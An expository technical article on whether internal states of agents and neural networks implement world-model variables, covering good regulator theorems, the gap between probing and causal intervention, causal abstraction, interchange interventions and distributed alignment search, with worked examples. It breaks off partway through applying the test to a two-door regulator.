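# Causal abstraction as a test of whether an internal state implements a world-model variable

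## Why optimal behaviour leaves the internal variable open

Causal abstraction is a theory of how a detailed description of a system, such as the activity of every unit in a neural network, relates to a simpler one that uses only a few variables. It grew out of work on causal models in statistics, computer science and philosophy. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use it to test claims experimentally, such as "this group of units represents the position of the pieces on the board". If a group of units implements a variable, changing the units should change the system's behaviour as changing the variable would.

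Good behaviour alone does not establish whether an internal state implements a world-model variable. An animal that finds food and a program that plays poker both act well in surroundings they can only partly observe, and each behaves as if something inside it kept track of the rest. Since 1970, several authors have tried to prove that such behaviour implies an internal record. Under stated conditions, the best of their theorems determines exactly what information a system must keep, but not which part of the system keeps it or in what form.

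### The good regulator theorem

The claim goes back to cybernetics, the post-war study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, a system that receives observations and chooses actions to bring about a good outcome. In their set-up, the state S of the controlled system and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. The state varies at random, and the regulator's policy is a table of probabilities P(R|S), with one row for each state. The regulator does better the more predictable it makes the outcome. Conant and Ashby measured predictability by the entropy of Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads across outcomes.

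In any given state, an optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. If the outcomes differed, shifting a little probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. Randomising between actions with the same outcome gains nothing, and removing it leaves one action for each state, which is a mapping from S to R. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them, between actions with different outcomes, leaves an entropy of about 0.65 bits, while always taking the better action reduces it to zero.

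The proof therefore yields a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby called such a policy a model because its actions are an image of the states under a mapping. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also satisfies this definition, and critics have long objected that this is too weak a notion of model. Conant and Ashby granted that some optimal regulators are not models, but set these aside as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accordingly read the result as covering only some good regulators. In their own successor theorem, an outside observer attributes beliefs to the regulator.

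Two further limits matter more here. The regulator in the proof receives the state S itself, so it has nothing to infer. The proof also describes the regulator only by P(R|S), a table of inputs and outputs, so it has no term for anything inside the regulator. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that there could "no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

### From the state to the posterior

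The mathematician's obvious repair is to hide the state, and Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, made it. In this version the regulator receives an observation X that may tell it only a little about S, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Everything that X reveals about S lies in the posterior, written P(S|X): the probabilities of the possible world states given what the regulator has observed. For each observation x the regulator must find the action r that maximises

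Σ P(s|x) · U(r, s), summed over the states s,

where U(r, s) is the expected utility of taking r in state s. The observation enters this formula only through the posterior. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator with no needless variation answers both in the same way. So the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the conclusion to regulators that minimise entropy, and adds a warning that applies to all the versions so far: they concern behaviour and not structure. One regulator might work through Bayes' rule at every step, while another looks up its action in a printed table of observations. If their actions agree, these theorems cannot tell them apart.

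To reach the inside, Wentworth gave the regulator a memory. The observation X arrives, the regulator computes a memory state M from it, and X is gone. Only then does a further input Y arrive, which settles the goal, and the regulator chooses its action from M and Y. The result needs four conditions:

1. The regulator plays optimally, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information comes in two instalments, X and later Y, and M alone carries anything about X forward.
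3. Storage is costly, so M holds the least information that still permits optimal play.
4. The set of goals is rich enough: for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one value of Y makes the optimal actions differ.

Under these conditions M is isomorphic to P(S|X). That is, two observations lead to the same memory state if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

The proof compares the regulator's strategies, where a strategy is the full list of its responses to every possible Y after a given observation. Wentworth assumed for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique. If two observations have the same posterior, they pose the same problem for every goal and so call for the same strategy. A minimal memory merges them, because distinguishing them would never affect the regulator's actions. If two observations have different posteriors, condition 4 implies that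 some goal requires different actions, so the strategies differ. Since the regulator's action depends on X only through M, the two memory states must also differ, whether or not the memory is minimal.

### A regulator with two doors

In a small example of the theorem, a prize is behind the left or right door with equal prior odds. The regulator takes two independent readings, each of which indicates the prize door with probability 0.8. It then learns whether its goal is to pick the prize door or the empty one. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and a wrong pick earns 0, but under either goal the regulator can decline to pick and receive 0.7 for certain.

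If both readings indicate the left door, the prize is there with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941, since the probability that both are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two readings that disagree leave the probability unchanged.

| Readings | How often | Posterior for "left" | Goal: prize door | Goal: empty door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
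| left, left | 0.34 | 0.941 | open left | open right |
| left, right | 0.16 | 0.5 | take 0.7 | take 0.7 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 0.5 | take 0.7 | take 0.7 |
| right, right | 0.34 | 0.059 | open right | open left |

The four reading pairs give three beliefs, each of which requires a different strategy, so the smallest memory that permits optimal play has three states. It holds about 1.58 bits, compared with 1.90 for a memory that records both readings in order. The regulator earns 0.864 on average with three states and at most 0.80 with two, for instance by storing only the first reading.

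Without the sure payoff, two memory states would be enough in this example. A regulator whose readings disagree could open either door with equal success, so it would lose nothing by remembering only the first reading. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved this more generally. If an agent only ever bets for or against an event at even terms, its best choices reveal which side of one half its probability lies on, but different probabilities can lead to identical bets. Choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning reveal how large the probability is, provided that the known chance varies enough. The sure payoff of 0.7 gives one such comparison, which suffices here only because two readings produce so few beliefs. With three readings, the posteriors for "left" would be 0.985, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.015. Both 0.985 and 0.8 exceed 0.7, so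 a regulator could merge them without doing any worse, unless some goal came with a sure payoff between them, such as 0.9.

The regulator does not have to be perfect, either. Nayebi derived a lower bound on regret, the share of attainable success that an agent forgoes, for any memory that merges histories calling for opposite, confident bets. In the two-door case, a regulator that stored "left, left" and "right, right" as the same memory state would win such bets half the time instead of 94.1% of the time, a regret of about 47%. Low regret thus rules out that merger, but with even-money bets it does not require the memory to distinguish a probability of 0.941 from one of 0.5.

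### What the theorem leaves open

An isomorphism guarantees a one-to-one match between memory states and beliefs, but it doesn't determine how the states are encoded. The three states could be three voltages, the words "red", "green" and "blue", or the numbers 0.941, 0.5 and 0.059, so a regulator's memory need not contain anything that resembles a probability. Wentworth noted this freedom in the encoding, and Nayebi states explicitly that two minimal memories that succeed on the same tasks agree up to an invertible recoding.

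The theorem also doesn't show where M is in a real network. M is a node in a diagram that stands for whatever carries information from the observation to the decision. In a network, that may be one layer or activity spread over thousands of units.

The theorem also allows the memory to be divided into parts in different ways. The three beliefs could be stored in a single switch with three positions, or in two binary switches, one for whether the readings agreed and the other for the door they favoured, with the second left in a fixed position when the readings disagreed. This freedom matters more when the hidden state has several components, such as the prize's location and its value. The theorem ties the memory to the joint posterior over both, but does not require one part of the memory for the location and another for the value. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth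 described the question of when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, and not just its black-box function, as a separate and more promising project.

Finally, most systems of interest, including trained neural networks, store more distinctions than they need. Without condition 3, only half of the proof holds. Different posteriors still require different memory states, so the posterior is still a function of the memory, and someone who knew that function could compute it. But the memory may now distinguish "left, right" from "right, left", and it may simply store the raw readings. Results for near-optimal agents are similar. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved that when two hidden conditions require incompatible actions at the same observed state, a sufficiently successful agent's memory must differ between them. They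 describe the result as showing that memory must separate the conditions, "but not how".

A much stronger demand on behaviour does not close the gap. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to do well on a large family of multi-step goals in an environment that it observes fully. Richens and colleagues show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy by giving it either-or goals and recording which alternative it pursues. The estimates become more accurate as the goals grow longer. The procedure does not examine the agent's internal states, and they note that it establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one for planning or anything else.

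### Causal models, interventions and mediation

A causal model can describe the effects of an internal state. It consists of variables, each with a function that determines its value from other variables and possibly from chance. For the two-door regulator, the variables are the prize's location, the two readings, the memory, the goal, the action and the payoff. The readings depend on the location and chance, the memory on the readings, the action on the memory and the goal, and the payoff on the action, the goal and the location.

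An intervention replaces a variable's function, usually with a constant, and lets the rest of the model run. Causal theorists write do(M = m) for setting M to the value m from outside. Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose the goal is to find the prize. When an onlooker observes the memory in its "left" state, the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.941, because the readings that put the memory in that state carry information about the prize. If an experimenter forces the memory into the "left" state regardless of the readings, the regulator still opens the left door, but the prize is there only half the time. Interventions are useful for finding out what a state does because they cut the state off from its usual causes while leaving its effects in place.

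A variable mediates an effect when the effect passes through it. In this regulator, the readings influence the action only through the memory. Two interventions would confirm this. If we change the readings while holding the memory fixed, the action stays the same. The regulator opens the other door if we instead keep the readings fixed and change the memory from "left" to "right". If changing the readings altered the action while the memory stayed fixed, the readings would have to affect the action by another route.

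### Decodable and used

The way Wentworth set up the problem guarantees mediation by the whole memory but not by some part of it, and probing, the most common method of looking inside neural networks, is not enough to establish the latter. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal state. If it succeeds on new cases, the quantity is decodable from that state. Yamin and colleagues used probes to test their theorem on agents in a maze where the "up" and "down" controls were sometimes swapped without notice. Once the agents with memory had tried one arm of the maze and returned to the fork, a probe could predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped, with 97 to 100% accuracy. For agents without memory, it did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the internal states of the agents with memory contained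 the information.

An agent's state can contain the information needed to recover the posterior without the agent acting on that information. Suppose the two-door regulator has two registers. A log holds the raw readings in order, and a tally holds the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" ones, which is +2, 0 or −2. The regulator uses only the tally when it acts. A probe could recover the posterior perfectly from either register. But changing the log from "left, left" to "right, right" has no effect on the regulator's behaviour, while changing the tally from +2 to −2 sends it to the other door. Because a probe is a function added by the researcher, its success shows that the quantity can be computed from the state, but not that the system itself computes it.

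Real networks can contain information that they don't use to produce their outputs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick out a value from among competitors. When it answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode many features of the task, but removing the directions they had found showed that the network did not specially depend on those directions.

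The mismatch can be partial. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's internal state into thousands of simpler features, then ranked these by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's own true-or-false answer. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and deleting random features in 1%. The features with high probe weights therefore had some effect on the answer, but those weights were a poor guide to how much.

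The mismatch also runs the other way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. The network has a vector of activity, or token, for each image patch and a summary token from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang intervened by patching, which means they copied a token from a run on one image into the same place in a run on another, then let the network finish. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that token left the answer unchanged. Other tokens also carried the count by then, so the network may have had spare copies that swapping one token didn't affect. In the middle layers, a probe could read little about the count from the same kind of token, but copying it could change the answer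 from 1 to 2.

A further trial by Huang and Chang is evidence against the middle-layer token implementing the count. They copied the token from a run on an image with three shapes into a run on an image with one. If the token had held the count, the answer should have become 3. It became 2, and never 3. The token affected the answer, but not in the way a change in the count would have.

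## What causal abstraction requires and how an interchange test checks it

Huang and Chang could reject the idea that their token held the count because they knew what changing the count would have done. Causal abstraction generalises this comparison between expected and observed effects. The low-level model describes the system in detail, and the high-level model contains only the variables that someone claims the system implements. Causal abstraction defines when interventions on the two models match. An interchange test checks for a match by copying internal states from one run of the system into another.

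### Exact transformation

The basic definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It uses two maps. The state map τ turns each state of the low-level model, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of the high-level model. The intervention map ω turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for every allowed intervention i,

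τ(P_L[do(i)]) = P_H[do(ω(i))],

where P_L[do(i)] is the probability distribution over low-level states after the intervention i. There are two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. We can intervene on the detailed model, let it run and translate what comes out, or we can translate the intervention and run the simple model instead. Both routes must give the same answer. When chance plays no part, each distribution shrinks to a single state, and the condition becomes τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L_i is the low-level model after the intervention and Run gives the values that its variables then take.

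Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a failure with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they are the same intervention in a model that contains only the total, but they have opposite effects on the heart. With a state map that adds LDL and HDL, the two routes therefore cannot give the same result for both diets.

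The definition also requires that ω map at least one low-level intervention to every intervention on the high-level model's list, so that any claim about setting a high-level variable describes something an experimenter could do to the system. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. If Y is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 is normally 1, then setting X2 to 0 corresponds to setting Y to 1, while setting both to 0 corresponds to setting Y to 0. The second low-level intervention extends the first, but setting Y to 0 would undo setting Y to 1 rather than extend it. The equation can hold in such a case, but the order condition excludes it.

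### How Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when the two are unrelated, such as a model of a thermostat and a model of an election. If the only intervention allowed is to leave each model alone, and one set of background conditions has all the probability, then each model ends in one particular state. The equation holds if τ sends every state of one model to the end state of the other, and it holds in the opposite direction too.

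Beckers and Halpern therefore required the match to survive any choice of probabilities for the background conditions. They proved that this amounts to a match case by case. There must be a map τ_U from low-level to high-level background conditions such that, for every condition u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

L(u, i) is the state the low-level model reaches under condition u after intervention i. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from a different formalism for causal models but avoids the thermostat problem in a similar way, because its consistency condition does not depend on the probabilities.

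If ω can be chosen freely, two models with different causal structures can also pass as abstractions of each other. Suppose a lamp copies a switch in one model, and the lamp and switch are unconnected in another. The only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the first model and setting both the switch and the lamp to the same value in the second. If ω pairs these interventions, each model passes as an abstraction of the other.

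To close this loophole, Beckers and Halpern let the state map fix the intervention map. Write Rst(x) for the set of all states in which the variables set by an intervention x have the values that x gives them. A low-level intervention x then corresponds to a high-level intervention y exactly when

τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

The equation requires the low-level states compatible with x to map onto all the high-level states compatible with y and no others. In the two-door regulator, the states with a tally of +2 map onto the high-level states with a belief in "left" of 0.941, so setting the tally to +2 counts as setting the belief to 0.941. If no y satisfies the equation, x has no counterpart and drops out of the comparison. A high-level model that matches under this rule is a τ-abstraction if τ also reaches every high-level state. This requirement excludes high-level models with extra variables that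 correspond to nothing in the system.

A τ-abstraction is strong if every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart and the match covers every low-level intervention that the rule translates. Many sensible simplifications are not strong. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a high-level model that contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If we set only the mass, suitable velocities and heights can still produce every combination of energies, so under the rule this corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model. But setting the mass changes both energies. The energy model is a τ-abstraction only if we always set all three quantities at once.

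### Constructive abstraction

In their last definition, which they expected to be the most useful in practice, Beckers and Halpern gave each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction whose state map splits into separate parts,

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), τ₂(z₂), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

where z₁ to zₙ are the values of n groups that do not overlap, and each τⱼ computes one high-level variable from one group. Any low-level variables left over belong to no high-level variable.

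We cannot set two high-level variables independently if their groups of low-level variables overlap. Suppose that in a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so any intervention that sets the upper count also restricts the left count. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, for example, the left count must be at least 2,500. Interventions on part of a group are also hard to translate into interventions on the high-level variable. If that variable is the number of votes cast by a group of voters, fixing a single voter's choice does not fix the number.

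Neural network researchers use the version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the separate groups but compares only interventions that set whole groups. This relaxes the rule of Beckers and Halpern, under which setting a leftover variable corresponds to doing nothing and so should have no effect on the high-level variables. In a network with many layers, the leftover units often lie between the units of interest and the output, so setting them would change the output. *Causal Abstraction* leaves such interventions out. It also proves that any constructive abstraction can be broken down into three operations: dropping the leftover variables, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that differ only in ways the high-level model ignores.

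It is not settled whether separate groups are an extra requirement. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still calls this a conjecture. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, thought it was probably false. He withdrew his original counterexample, which concerned particles and fluids, and proposed another in the comments. In it, the low-level model stores several values in scrambled positions, along with a variable that records how they were scrambled, and the high-level model contains the same values in their proper order. Every high-level value then depends on the variable that records the scrambling, so the groups overlap. He did not prove that every other state map would also give overlapping groups. The example is relevant in practice because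 a computer program often stores a quantity at an address that varies from run to run, so no fixed group of memory cells holds it.

### A circuit inside a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a network small enough to check by hand. The network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. Psychologists have given this task to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons.

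The high-level model is a circuit of three "same or different" gates. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. Gate B1 gives 1 if A1 and A2 are the same and 0 if they differ. Gate B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and gate C does so for B1 and B2. The value of C is the answer.

The low-level model is a network with inputs x1 to x4 and two hidden layers of four units each. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into zero:

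- First hidden layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).
- Second hidden layer: k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4).
- Output: y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4).

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". When the inputs are 0 or 1, p = h1 + h2 is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and q = h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). If p and q are both 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, so the output is again 0. If only one of them is 1, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different".

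The two weights in the last layer must be negative. If they were +0.99, the output for two differing pairs would be 1.98 instead of 0, so copies of the paper that show +0.99 have lost the minus signs. *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in the corresponding formula for the larger network that this one simplifies.

The proposed grouping assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and y to C, and leaves the second hidden layer unassigned. The map for B1 gives 1 ("same") when h1 and h2 are equal and 0 ("different") otherwise, and the map for B2 does the same for h3 and h4. Each map gives 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the circuit doesn't represent the direction of a difference, although the network distinguishes it.

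### Swapping a state between two runs

An interchange intervention tests such a grouping. It needs a base input, on which the system runs, and a source input, which supplies a value for one internal part. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the system on the source and record the activity of the group under test.
2. Run it on the base, but set the group to the recorded activity. Let everything downstream run as usual, and note the output.
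3. Do the same in the high-level model: find the variable's value on the source, set the variable to that value in a run on the base, and note the output.
4. Compare the two outputs, then repeat for other bases and sources and for every variable in the hypothesis.

An interchange test on the small network can use (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 0) as the source. In the base, both pairs match, so the answer is "same". In the source, both pairs differ, so they also share the same relation and the answer is again "same". The test then copies h1 and h2 from the source run into the run on the base.

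| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |

In the circuit, the same swap sets B1 to "different" while B2 remains "same", so C becomes "different", which matches the network's output. The base and the source each lead to "same" on their own, so the change cannot come from copying the source's answer along with the two units. The network must combine the first pair's relation from the source run with the second pair's relation from the base run.

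When the output is a number, a single swap can distinguish between several hypotheses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, and ask whether some location in it holds x + y. The network normally outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, copying its source value into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network didn't use the location, the output would remain 6. One agreement could be a coincidence, so the definition requires agreement for every base and source, which for three digits means a thousand inputs and a million pairs. A test for the location that holds z must also accompany the test for the location of x + y.

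High-level models also predict what happens when we set several variables at once, and we can check this by copying from several sources. In the small network, we keep (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base. We copy h1 and h2 from (0, 1, 1, 1), where only the first pair differs, and h3 and h4 from (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the second does. Each source on its own gives "different". Together they set both gates to "different", so the circuit predicts "same". The network's first hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 0) and its output is 0, which matches the prediction.

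After this double swap, the base input should not affect the answer. In this network it cannot, because the output depends on the inputs only through these four units. If a network also had a direct path from the inputs to the output that bypassed these units, a double swap could reveal that B1 and B2 do not carry everything that affects the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also describe a larger version of the network, which compares three shapes and so has 81 possible inputs. They count 6,561 single-source swaps for each of the two relations and 531,441 double-source swaps, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Researchers can also copy a state from a run that already includes a swap, which helps to trace an effect along one path through a network.

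### Why the swapped values come from real runs

An experimenter could instead set h1 and h2 to any numbers, but the result could be misleading. In the small network, inputs of 0 and 1 give these two units only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose we set them to (1, 1) in the run on (1, 1, 0, 0). The units are equal, so a map that only checks for equality gives "same" for the first pair, and the circuit predicts the answer "same". But p is now 2 and q is 0, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". This mismatch is no evidence about how the network handles the inputs it receives, because no input produces this state.

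Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the map undefined for values that no input produces. They build it from real runs by mapping the group's activity on each input to the value the high-level variable takes on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activity in the group but different values of the high-level variable. The group then cannot implement the variable, because it lacks the information to distinguish those values.

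Because the states are copied from real runs, the experimenter also need not know in advance how the system encodes them, which the optimality theorems do not specify. To put a memory into the state that stands for "left", we only have to run the system on readings that favour the left door and copy the resulting state. However, we cannot infer from agreement on these copied states what the system would do in others.

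### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a simple model on every swap. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the system gives the output that the high-level model predicts. With n possible inputs and one source,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ [N(b, G ← s) = H(b, V ← s)], summed over all bases b and sources s,

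where N(b, G ← s) is the network's output on b when its group G takes the activity it has on s, and H(b, V ← s) is the high-level model's output when its variable V takes the value it has on s. The square bracket counts 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes hands and IIA reduces to the ordinary rate at which the two models agree. In a high-level model like the circuit, where neither of the tested variables feeds into the other, an IIA of 100% over all inputs and all combinations of variables amounts to constructive abstraction. Lower scores belong to approximate abstraction, for which there are also other measures of error.

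Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that is easy to score by hand. A network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and must report whether both are true. It has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It answers all four inputs correctly. The hypothesis is that h1 implements the first input and h2 the second. Take the base (0, 1) and copy h1 from the source (1, 1). The high-level model now has two true inputs and predicts "true". But h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base, so their sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false".

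This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source for h1, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. The hypothesis is still false as stated, because both units depend on both inputs. The score is high largely because the high-level model predicts "false" in 12 of the 16 cases. A network that always answered "false" would have an IIA of 75%, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without that kind of baseline.

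### Alignment maps

The network in this example does keep its two inputs separate, but each hidden unit mixes them because the pair is rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first of these recovered coordinates instead of h1 gives the predicted output in every case, so IIA rises to 100%.

A rotation of this kind is an alignment map, an invertible recoding of the internal state that comes before the grouping into variables. Because it is invertible, it loses no information, and the recoded model describes the same system in other coordinates. If F is the function that computes the low-level variables and R is the alignment map, the recoded model has the function

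F*(v*) = R(F(R⁻¹(v*))).

We find out what the recoded model does by decoding its state, letting the original system act on it, and encoding the result. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a system L implements a computation H if H is a constructive abstraction of the recoded model R(L) for some alignment map R in a chosen class, such as the rotations or all invertible linear maps. They and others call R a translation.

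The step matters because trained networks usually spread a quantity over many units, each of which also helps represent other quantities. It would also deal with Wentworth's scrambled values. Putting the values in order is an invertible recoding as long as the variable that records the scrambling is kept, and afterward each value has its own location.

Intervening on a recoded variable is more complicated than setting a unit to a constant. To change the first rotated coordinate of the two-unit network without changing the second, we have to change both units by amounts that depend on their current activity. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover such operations, provided they combine with one another as ordinary interventions do.

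If we allow a broad class of alignment maps, much of the match between a circuit and a causal model can come from the recoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the task of comparing two pairs. One gate, D1, is 1 when the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses it. Another gate, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Define a new variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are the same and 0 when they differ. It always equals B2 in the three-gate circuit, and the map from (D1, D2) to (D1, new variable) is invertible. In these coordinates, the system is the three-gate circuit. However, to set the recoded B1 to "same", we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 to check only the second pair. Like the regulator's log of raw readings, D1 has no effect on the output on its own. Whether the circuit nevertheless implements B1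 depends on which alignment maps we allow, and critics of the test argue that unrestricted non-linear maps would let almost anything pass.

### Distributed alignment search

We can see which rotation to use in the two-unit network, but we have to search for it in a trained network. Earlier studies searched through groups of units, but there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32, and this search would still miss a quantity spread across all 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step reduction of error used to train the network.

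The researcher first chooses a layer, a high-level model and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each high-level variable. These coordinates span a subspace, a set of directions in the space of the layer's possible activities. For a base b and a source s, the method computes the layer's activity on both, h(b) and h(s), and multiplies each by the rotation matrix R. It keeps the base's rotated coordinates except for those assigned to the variable, which it takes from the source. Then it rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run. In a formula,

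h_new = R⁻¹(P₀·R·h(b) + P₁·R·h(s)),

where P₁ keeps the assigned coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. With several sources, each supplies the coordinates of one variable.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after this swap and the output the high-level model predicts, summed over many bases and sources. It is small when the network gives high probability to the predicted answer. Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights frozen, so it cannot add the hypothesized computation to the network. An extensive search over R could still find a direction that happens to produce the right answers.

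A rotation might fit the swaps it was trained on and fail on others, so the result needs to be tested on bases and sources not used in training. For their main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues generated 640,000 examples to train the rotation and 19,200 to test it, but the accuracies in their main tables come from the training data. With 16 hidden units this hardly matters, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and could not memorise 640,000 examples.

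In that experiment, they trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of objects and tested whether it had learned the three-gate circuit. Each object was a random vector, and the network answered correctly on vectors it had never seen. In the first layer of the 16-unit version, DAS reached an IIA of 100% with eight rotated coordinates for each of the two relations. The best grouping of unrotated units that their search found reached 60%, and the unrotated grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The IIA for DAS fell to 57% in the second layer and to 50%, which is chance, in the third. The two relations could therefore be swapped separately in the first layer but not in the later ones, presumably because the network had combined them by then.

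A rival high-level model whose only internal variable was the first object's identity solves the task just as well, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the first layer was at most 52%. The researchers also trained another rotation within the subspace they had found for the left pair's relation and could not recover the first object's identity there either, so the subspace held the relation without the objects.

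In another experiment, the researchers took BERT, a language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the relation between the two words. But when the researchers searched within this subspace for the identity of a word, the IIA was 97 to 98%. The subspace therefore largely stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The perfect score did not establish whether the model had already computed the relation at that layer. The missing held-out scores also matter more here, since a rotation of BERT's 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters and the training sets had at most 24,000 examples.

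As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the pair-comparison task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because some of the many random directions happened to push the output the right way. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence when the layer is small or when a random network of the same size scores much lower.

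### The two-door regulator under the test

For the regulator with two doors, the high-level model has the readings, a belief with three possible values, the goal, and an action that depends on the belief and the goal. In the base run, both readings indicated the right door, and in the source run, both indicated the left. We copy the memory from the source run into the base run after the readings are gone and before the goal arrives.

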